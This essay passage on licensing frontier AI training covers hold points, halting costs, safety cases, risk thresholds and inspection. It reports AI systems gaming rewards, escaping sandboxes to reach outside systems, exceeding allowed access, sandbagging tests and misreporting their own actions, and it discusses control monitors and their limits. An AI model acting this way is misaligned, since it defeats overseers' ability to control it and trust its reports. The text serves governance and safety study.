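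The regulator licenses the developer's precautions, not the model. An official who can't predict whether a model will be good at hacking can still hire people to attack the building's network, order a drill to check that the night shift can stop a run, and refuse permission if the developer fails either test. These tests don't require an accurate forecast of the model's abilities, although the official still uses the forecast to help decide how strong the precautions must be.

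This is a good reply if the regulator actually does these things, but the sceptic is right if it only reads the application. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. A regulator could require applicants to submit the dissenting report with the safety case, which would help it read the application more critically.

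The reply will not satisfy people who think a sufficiently capable model would defeat any precautions. They would want the regulator to refuse some runs however good the security looks. Avin's flow chart does include a "very high" risk category, in which training is a serious criminal offence. But the regulator would have to put a project in that category based on the model's expected abilities, and an applicant facing a ban would have a strong incentive to forecast a weaker model.

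## How would hold points during training work?

Once a training run is under way, a regulator no longer has to rely on the developer's forecast, because testers can measure what each saved version of the model can do. A developer that forecast a weak model to get its run approved would have to explain test results showing a stronger one. The designers of a hold point have to decide what triggers it, whether training stops during testing, and who may allow the run to continue.

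### What could trigger a stop

The simplest trigger is compute. The developer stops each time the total computing used in the run has grown by a set multiple, and both sides know in advance roughly when that will be. If the count starts at C₀ and the run ends at C₁, with a stop after each increase by a factor of *m*, the number of stops on the way is

ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ ln(m), rounded down

Going from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a fiftyfold increase. With a stop at each fourfold increase the formula gives 2.8, so there are two stops, at 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. With a stop at each doubling it gives 5.6, so there are five. Suppose the whole run takes 100 days of computing at a steady speed:

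| Rule | Stops after day | Longest stretch without a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each fourfold increase | 8, 32 | 68 days |
| Each doubling | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 36 days |

The stops bunch together near the start. That makes sense if abilities grow with each multiplication of compute, but under the fourfold rule the run could go more than two months without outside review. Compute is also a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model. Reinforcement learning that added a quarter to the compute of this run would bring it to 6.25 × 10²⁶, just short of the next stop under either rule, and could still greatly change the model's behaviour. A second trigger based on elapsed time, such as a stop at least every 30 days, would cover both gaps.

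A test result measures dangerous capabilities more directly than either of the other triggers. In the last section's worked application, the developer had to stop if any version completed more than 70% of the simulated break-ins. But somebody has to schedule the tests, so this trigger can't replace the others. Prediction error is a partial exception, because developers can track it throughout pre-training and could stop the run automatically when it falls to a set level.

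Tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when staff began using it, failed in new ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and monitored whole sequences of the model's actions before it restored limited access.

That stop was triggered by an incident, and such stops work only if somebody notices the incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the timetable OpenAI set itself after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they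 can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Like a permission gate, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

### The intervals developers set themselves

Developers have already promised to run tests at set multiples of compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities, called for tests at least every time "effective compute" doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as if they were extra computing. Testers would fine-tune the model to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for tests at every fourfold increase or every three months.

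Whether a developer tests at every twofold or every fourfold increase in compute could matter. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, has emerged over about a fivefold increase in compute. A developer testing at each fourfold increase might find a similar ability almost absent at one test and almost fully developed at the next.

OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have dropped their compute intervals. OpenAI's 2025 revision relied more on automated tests that could keep up with models updated without full retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now commits to a Risk Report every three to six months, according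 to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That deadline applies only to the report and does not require a training run to stop.

Promises to halt development have weakened too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine covered how often to test, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Two months later, Anthropic, one of the eight, rolled back its promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

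OpenAI has kept a related commitment. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability. The company applied this requirement to Astra in August 2026.

### Halting, or testing while training continues

Stopping a large cluster is expensive. At an assumed $2 an hour for each accelerator (the specialised chip that does the training), 100,000 of them cost $4.8 million a day whether or not they are working. A ten-day stop would cost $48 million, adding 10% to the $480 million computing bill for the 100-day run above.

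The true cost could be lower if the developer can use the chips for other work during the stop, or higher if a rival gets ahead. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

The alternative is to copy a saved model state to separate machines and test it there while training continues. If the tests need 2,000 accelerators for ten days, they cost just under $1 million, and the model will have trained for ten more days by the time the results arrive. If the state was saved at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run's total compute would more than double in that time, so it would pass the next doubling before the test results from the last one were ready. If the state was saved at 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, total compute would grow by only about 31%.

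Ten days may be too short in either case. A model saved partway through pre-training has had no post-training, so testers must do some themselves before they can see what it can do. Even then, OpenAI treats the abilities found in a single attempt as a lower bound on what others might get from the model.

If the tests go badly, the developer can discard the later training and return to the saved state, which the builders at Hinkley Point C cannot do with poured concrete. The case for halting training during the tests therefore depends on how much harm the model could do in that time.

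Let *p* be the chance that the saved state is dangerous, *H* the cost of ten days' computing, and *D* the harm a dangerous model would do in those ten days. Halting costs *H* every time. Continuing costs *H* + *D*, but only with probability *p*, because the developer discards the work only if the tests go badly. (The tests themselves cost the same either way.) Halting is cheaper on average when

D > H × (1 − p) ÷ p

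If *H* is $48 million and *p* is 10%, the harm *D* would have to exceed $432 million to justify the stop. If *p* is 1%, it would have to exceed about $4.75 billion. Nobody can estimate *p* or *D* with much confidence, and someone worried about an uncontrollable model would say that *D* has no useful upper limit. But the calculation still helps to show when a halt is justified. While a model only predicts text and its weights are well protected, it can do very little harm during the tests, so testing alongside training is probably enough. Once reinforcement learning begins and the model can use tools, it can do more harm during the tests, and testing alongside training may not be enough.

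### The stops of 2026

Developers stopped or held back training several times in 2026, always voluntarily. The government's suspension of Fable 5 concerned the use of a finished model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first of these stops, in February, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview. The company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing what its trainers intended. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling on disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. Three days on the example cluster would cost $14.4 million.

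The problem affected more than one run. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", each consisting of a task, the software in which the model attempts it and a way of scoring the result. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

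OpenAI stopped some work that summer because of the July break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Immediately after the break-in, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned run until 28 August and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it because new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

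Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during testing. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. Anthropic restarted most reinforcement learning with a new classifier to detect models trying to escape their environments. Some environments were still on hold at the end of August, awaiting a manual review or a better classifier.

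OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot it should not have been able to access. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 30 November it was writing about the pause in the past tense, but it is unclear when the pause ended or on what evidence.

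Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company says it made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

| Stop | Cause | Length | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking during a run | Three days' training discarded | Changed environments |
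| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments and accidental training on reasoning | About a month, for changes to environments | Repairs and a fresh review |
| OpenAI, summer | July break-in; evidence about Astra's abilities | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, new requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Several weeks; longer for some environments | New classifier; manual review for some |
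| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Unclear | Additional safeguards promised |
| Anthropic, autumn | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks | Not stated |

None of the companies describes any of these stops as a test scheduled at a multiple of compute. Most came after something had already gone wrong, which supports having an incident trigger but is little evidence of whether scheduled stops would have caught the problems sooner. The February case suggests they could, if the testers looked at behaviour as well as ability.

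The pauses varied in length because the repairs did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that pacing should mean enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than a fixed delay. The same is true of a hold point, since a ten-day pause is not in itself evidence of safety. But the standard for resuming then matters a great deal, and in August OpenAI set its own. Less than a month after the large run restarted, the agent reached the chatbot. That may have happened in a different run, and an outside regulator might have accepted the same controls. Still, a regulator should want confirmation that the developer has installed new controls and evidence that they work, such as a record of failed escape attempts.

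### Why reinforcement learning strengthens the case

A model that escapes its environment during reinforcement learning can harm other people before the developer has a product to submit for review. A permission check at release, or even at internal deployment, comes too late to prevent this.

There is still little evidence of harm during training itself. The most serious incidents of the summer happened in tests, and a model reaching a public chatbot is minor compared with one breaking into another company. But models in training can have the same abilities and tools as models in tests.

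Reinforcement learning can also teach harmful behaviour, because it strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic and OpenAI have both named their training environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. It then tested the model in scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents, where another AI system simulated the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It would also interfere with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the model behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

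This was an extreme case because Anthropic had picked only faulty environments. The company also had an interest in showing that its usual checks make a difference. Still, the case suggests a better trigger than compute for this part of training. A regulator could require the developer to stop before giving a model new tools or access, or adding a new class of environments. The developer's staff would check individual environments, as Anthropic's did after April, and the regulator would examine a sample.

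Sean Heelan would go further. In thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he complains that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must happen while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a developer should have to guarantee that its training will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some interference if the company could easily pay for the damage and did, but he thinks the situation could be very different if the damage has no limit.

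### What OpenAI would require before a run continues

Besides the precautions and the written dissent described in the last section, the guidelines in OpenAI's September paper on safety cases for training set several conditions for continuing a run:

- The developer tracks how often a model recognises that it is being tested and sets thresholds that block further progress. A model that knows it is in a test may behave well only for the test.
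- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not reward the model for hiding it.
- Security staff use saved states from frontier runs to attack the training environment and find its weaknesses, after checking that this is safe.
- An urgent alert pauses the run automatically if nobody responds in time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the developer immediately activates its plan for pausing all affected runs.

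The first four come from The Indian Express. The last, from 卜, is the most like a licence, because permission to train would depend on the safety case staying valid after approval.

The guidelines also hold named people responsible for the decision. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with one element changed or removed, and the company publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

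OpenAI presented all this as initial guidance. In November it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that models need a safety review to advance from research to internal use, and again from internal use to release. This is a change from testing at intervals, because work can't proceed until the result is in. But OpenAI has published no general pass mark for the reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strong a safety case has to be.

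thezvi thinks full adoption would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice, but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One worry is the approach of listing risks, since a list can leave out the risk that matters. Another is that he does not see attempts counted as incidents when a safeguard blocks them or the model itself gives up for tactical reasons. A regulator should probably adopt that point, because a blocked attempt is a warning that costs nobody anything.

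### Who should release a run

The senior leaders who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines all work for the company that wants the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management controls every veto.

Internal reviewers can also get used to warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, so faulty ones stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A licence could require the developer to record the reasons for each dismissal, so that the regulator or an outside inspector at the company could check a sample later.

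Software and any responsible employee should be able to stop a run quickly, because no regulator could answer an alert within 30 minutes. Letting the run continue can take longer, and the level of approval can depend on the reason for the stop. Staff could approve this after a false alarm, and senior leaders after a fault that harmed nobody. Only the regulator could approve starting reinforcement learning, or continuing after a breach of the ability ceiling in the licence or an incident that reached systems outside the company. Nuclear regulation divides authority over its hold points in much the same way.

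The regulator would have to work to a timetable, because each day of delay costs $4.8 million on the example cluster. If the regulator missed its deadline, the run should stay stopped, since otherwise a slow review would have the same effect as an approval. The developer could reasonably object to paying for the regulator's delay, so a law might let training continue during the review if the model had no tools or outside connection.

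The common limits OpenAI proposed in November are a step towards this kind of rule, but InfoCom notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments might have.

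## What would have to be shown before internal use and release?

A model can pass every hold point in training and still be unsafe once people give it real tasks, tools and data. The developer's own staff usually have access to it for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A licensing law could require permission before internal use, before release to customers, or before both.

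### Why internal use may need its own gate

The version of a model used inside a company often has more power and fewer restraints than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies use for research and which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change some of it and start training runs. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, so a careless or disloyal employee could make it cause harm.

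In an internal test of the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published the results on a public website, as the task's general instructions asked. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it. In this case, the method was a harmless technique for training small models.

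A model can also be leaked or stolen. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days copies were spreading online. The Centre for Future Generations essay *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites that leak as a reason not to rely on tests before release, because those tests can come too late to prevent a theft.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared absent. California, New York and the EU's code of practice now expect developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, but not to ask permission. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says existing rules touch on internal use without specifying what developers must disclose. Kwon and Casper add that California's rules on internal use depend partly on the word "extensively", which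 the law does not define. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with these laws covers internal use only for the risk that a model evades human oversight, and only in some cases.

The law would have to define when internal use begins. It can't forbid all contact with a new model, because staff have to test the model before anyone can decide whether it is fit to use. A regulator could require approval at the point where OpenAI already has its own safety review, between research and practical use by employees. Or it could require approval later, only for what *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* calls "privileged tasks", which include AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems. Under the second option, staff could use a new model to summarise documents without the regulator's approval, but would need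 approval to use it to help build its successor.

Staff who use a model find faults that tests miss, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. A regulator that demanded complete proof of safety before any internal use would lose this evidence. It would do better to approve limited use by a few monitored staff, then wider use if the results are good, much as nuclear commissioning proceeds in stages.

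### The parts of a release safety case

Suppose a developer wants to sell online access to a new model, and the regulator's main worry is that criminals will use it to attack hospitals or power grids.

The safety case starts with a claim more specific than "the model is safe", so that someone could check it. For example, the developer might claim that the chance of the model materially contributing to a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion, is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The probability is invented for this example, but the thresholds for deaths and cost are the ones OpenAI uses to define severe harm.

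In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, known as scheming, but did not define severe harm. An outside team reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The team had to choose its own definition, a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

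The developer would next have to describe the intended use, including who will have the model, which tools it can reach, and what the developer will be able to see. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included memory and tools. A model that helps one team with experiments is much less dangerous than the same model with access to the code for Android. Buhl and colleagues expect most frontier safety cases to have a broad scope because the models are general-purpose, but suggest that developers may have to argue for particular applications as the models get stronger.

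The developer then reports what the model can do with its safeguards switched off. Customers will find better ways to use the model after release, so the developer has to add a margin to the test results. Buhl and colleagues, in their example, allow for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, as well as for substantial further training. The developer has to prepare a new safety case once those allowances are used up.

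If the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards will prevent it from doing so. The developer would have to describe the refusals, classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, report the results of determined attempts to defeat them, and explain why those attempts were at least as good as the ones criminals will make.

Some risk will remain, and the developer has to say how much and why it is acceptable. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument and concluded that the argument would hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the risks those weaknesses left nor explained why they were acceptable. In older industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, a designated "risk owner" documents what the company did about each remaining risk and decides whether to accept it or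 spend more on reducing it.

The last part sets the conditions of operation, which might include what monitoring must be running, how quickly the developer must respond when someone defeats a safeguard, which events suspend the permission, and when it expires. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model might no longer hold. A licence could make such conditions binding, including those on updates.

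### Unable to do harm, or able but contained?

A developer can argue that a model is safe enough in two main ways. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is incapable of causing a given harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards will prevent it.

DeepMind argued in two steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. It first claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It based this claim on a comparison with employees, since ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. Its tests then indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

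Barrett and colleagues respond by citing two accidents. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Neither accident involved stealth. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and accidents are imperfect evidence about deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike case still shows that access to an important system can matter more than the ability to hide.

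Inability arguments will also stop working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to depend on them and later ones to need alternatives. Besides control, they listed arguments that a model can be trusted not to use its abilities for harm, and arguments that other AI systems have verified its safety. They warned that none of these alternatives had well-established methods, and that developers would need them just as the stakes were rising. OpenAI already needs an alternative for cyberattack, because it can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to be dangerous.

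A control argument usually relies on several layers of safeguards. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same trick defeats all three, as many as one in ten could get through. The developer must therefore show that its layers have different weaknesses, which is hard when, for example, two of them are language models trained on similar data.

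OpenAI tested the new monitoring for its long-running model by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The test is useful evidence about failures the company already knew of, but a regulator should also hire its own people to look for new ones.

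### How much the tests can prove

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

In OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control, a model in the lowest tier can understand that it is being tested if someone prompts it, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A second-tier model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. An inability argument needs evidence that the model is below the second tier, but a second-tier model could hide its abilities during testing and appear to be below it.

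Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerous, and *q* the chance that a dangerous model would get a low score. If harmless models always score low, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is

p × q ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that all safe models score low on the test. If only 5% of dangerous models would also score low, a low score reduces the chance of danger to about 1%. If half of them would score low because they hide their ability, the chance is still about 11%. The score is the same in both cases, so the regulator needs separate evidence about how often dangerous models would score low. For example, testers could train a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score suddenly jumps, which would suggest that the original was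 hiding its ability.

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's evidence in a similar way. They gave no figures because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers also argued that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings. They wanted evidence about how DeepMind had developed the model and how it manages safety.

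Tests of safeguards have a statistical limit too. If testers make *n* independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar attempts by customers would succeed. Real attackers also learn from each other and repeat whatever works.

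A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one, because a good one could come from a model that is hiding its faults. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue with a task without asking the user for permission. The tests were good enough to stop a release, but if GPT-6.1 had matched GPT-6 Astra, the result would have shown only that it was no worse than a model already in use.

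### What level of risk is acceptable?

British safety regulators sort risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable in almost any circumstances. In the middle band, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP. In the bottom band, regulators usually ask for nothing further. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance puts the top of the middle band at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public, and the bottom at 1 in 1 million. For nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's corresponding targets are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for each site.

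"Reasonably practicable" is a demanding standard. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In rough terms, the operator may leave out a measure costing *C* only if

C > k × (p₁ − p₂) × H

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances of harm without and with the measure, *H* is the size of the harm in money, and *k* is a number above one that tilts the balance towards safety. Regulators don't set one value of *k* for every case.

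A monitoring system might cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year. If *k* is 3, the developer must spend up to three times that, or $30 million, so it must buy the system. But if the system actually cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, the limit is only $3 million and the developer may refuse. Nuclear engineers can often estimate such chances from decades of data on equipment failures, but for a new AI model, a tenfold error would be unsurprising.

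Frontier AI has no agreed limit on risk and no equivalent of ALARP. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. As one precaution, OpenAI treats a model as over a capability threshold when it cannot rule this out. But the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", and the company gives no figure for how likely a severe incident is allowed to be.

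Buhl and colleagues expected that early safety cases could use broadly worded objectives, or capability thresholds as a substitute for measured risk, and move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improved. In their account, developers would choose their own arguments and regulators would typically set the objectives.

Feakins and colleagues think the field has moved too far from the practice it borrowed from, partly by concentrating on deployment. In established industries, engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others and record what is left, and the safety case explains that work. Frontier AI researchers focus on catastrophes, so they can overlook a known fault, such as a model pursuing a badly specified goal, until it threatens thousands of lives. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack,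 without an argument connecting the two. Another paper implies that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for weak models, but Feakins and colleagues expect them to matter more as models get stronger.

Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP to deal with the possibility of human extinction, which would make the harm in a risk assessment seem infinite. This doesn't quite work because, if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to even the smallest reduction in risk, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

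A regulator could still use the more practical side of ALARP. British inspectors normally begin by asking whether the operator follows recognised good practice, before calculating any probabilities. An AI regulator could likewise ask why a developer has not adopted an effective safeguard that a competitor already uses. This would bring weaker companies up to the level of the best, but even the best might be inadequate. The regulator would therefore also need an upper limit on risk, which legislators would have to choose without reliable figures.

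### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that the developer can withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, it gives this up.

| | Internal use | Online service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Staff and company systems | Customers | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Main safeguards | Isolation, permissions, monitoring | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Refusals trained into the model |
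| Who can remove the safeguards | Authorised staff | The developer | Any skilled user |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes, unless someone has copied it | Yes | No |

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 worldwide on the day the government's directive arrived. If it had published the weights, the government could have ordered it to take down the download page, but people would have kept their copies. An order wouldn't recover stolen weights either, so a developer that can't protect its weights should have to meet much of the standard for publication before it lets staff use the model.

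Most control arguments fail once the weights are public. The developer can't monitor a stranger's computer, and the stranger can train the refusals away with a few examples, for as little as $200 according to CFG. The developer is left with an inability argument, which has to hold after hostile fine-tuning and with any tools people build later. A one-year margin may be enough for an online service, because its permission can expire, but published weights stay available indefinitely.

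A mistake also does more harm when the weights are public. Suppose a model causes $2 million of harm a month. If the developer notices after three months and withdraws it, the total is $6 million, but if the weights are public and people use them for five years, the total is $120 million.

A regulator could therefore approve an online service despite some doubt, provided the developer monitors it closely and can switch it off. For published weights, the same doubt should count against approval. Many models could still meet this stricter standard, because it is reasonable to publish a model that stays far below every dangerous threshold after experts have tried to train it for harm. Refusing the others would mean losing some benefits, since researchers can study an open model in ways that an online service doesn't allow, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another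 company.

A developer might argue that its model is no more dangerous than models that people can already download. Buhl and colleagues accept comparison with existing systems as a form of argument, and it is fair here because refusing approval would prevent little harm. But if each new model may be slightly more capable than the last, many small steps could lead to a very dangerous model that no regulator would have approved in a single step. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with those available on a set date.

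The developer could also run the model as an online service for some months before publishing it. Monitoring would reveal misuse that nobody had predicted while the developer could still withdraw the model. Monitoring would provide less evidence of what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the regulator would still need the results of hostile fine-tuning before it allowed publication.

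## What can inspectors check when there is no plant?

A licence does little good if the regulator can't check whether the developer is meeting its conditions. Nuclear and offshore inspectors do this largely by visiting the site. At a power station they examine pumps, welds and backup generators, read maintenance and test records, and watch the operators deal with a simulated emergency. On an oil platform they can compare the permits for the day's work with what the crew is doing. British law lets inspectors enter a site, copy records and require people to answer questions.

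Much of an inspector's work in the nuclear and offshore industries is comparing documents with physical objects. On the night of the Piper Alpha disaster, the crew started a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its safety valve. Anyone who went to the pipework could have seen that the valve was missing, regardless of the paperwork. A reactor vessel that passes inspection in March will also be the same vessel in June.

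Inspectors can count the chips used for a training run and read the electricity meters. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. But the licensed model is a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The safeguards are also software, so an engineer could switch off a classifier for some customers and switch it back on before the inspector arrives.

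### Registers, logs and fingerprints

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what outsiders can verify now or soon, including how much computing power a company has, how it divides that power between training and answering users, where the chips are, and where the training data came from.

The simplest tool is a register of chips and data centres. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of owner, and auditing a random sample. This is ordinary stock-taking that regulators could start soon. Data centres would also send auditors anonymised reports of how they use their chips. Auditors could check these reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to random chips. If a chip doesn't solve its puzzle in time, it may be in use for an undeclared run.

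If a company has secretly diverted a fraction *f* of its chips, and the auditor tests *n* of them at random, the chance of testing at least one diverted chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips have been diverted, testing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. However, the auditor learns only that a chip is busy. The company can reply that the chip was answering customers, and the auditor needs other records to check this. Smuggled chips also will not appear in a register.

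Inspectors could learn more from signed training logs. During a run, the developer would send the regulator a signed fingerprint of each saved model state. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes, so the developer could not swap in a different file later. An inspector could then pick a stretch of the run, repeat it from the saved state with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches. Repeating 1% of the $480 million run in the earlier example would cost about $4.8 million.

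Repeating the same calculation on many chips can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. The inspector also can't use an accurate log of one run to detect a second run that has no log.

The equipment for this kind of checking mostly does not exist yet. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, which all parties had verified, to run checks without exposing secrets. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research into verification.

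Inspectors could also use fingerprints to check that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. The method is well established, and software companies already use it to check downloads. But someone has to compute the fingerprint on the machines that serve customers, and the developer controls those machines. Developers may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint, so the regulator would have to test and record the compressed version too. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the safeguards around them, so it might not show whether a customer is getting Claude Fable 5 or the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.

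### Evaluators inside the company

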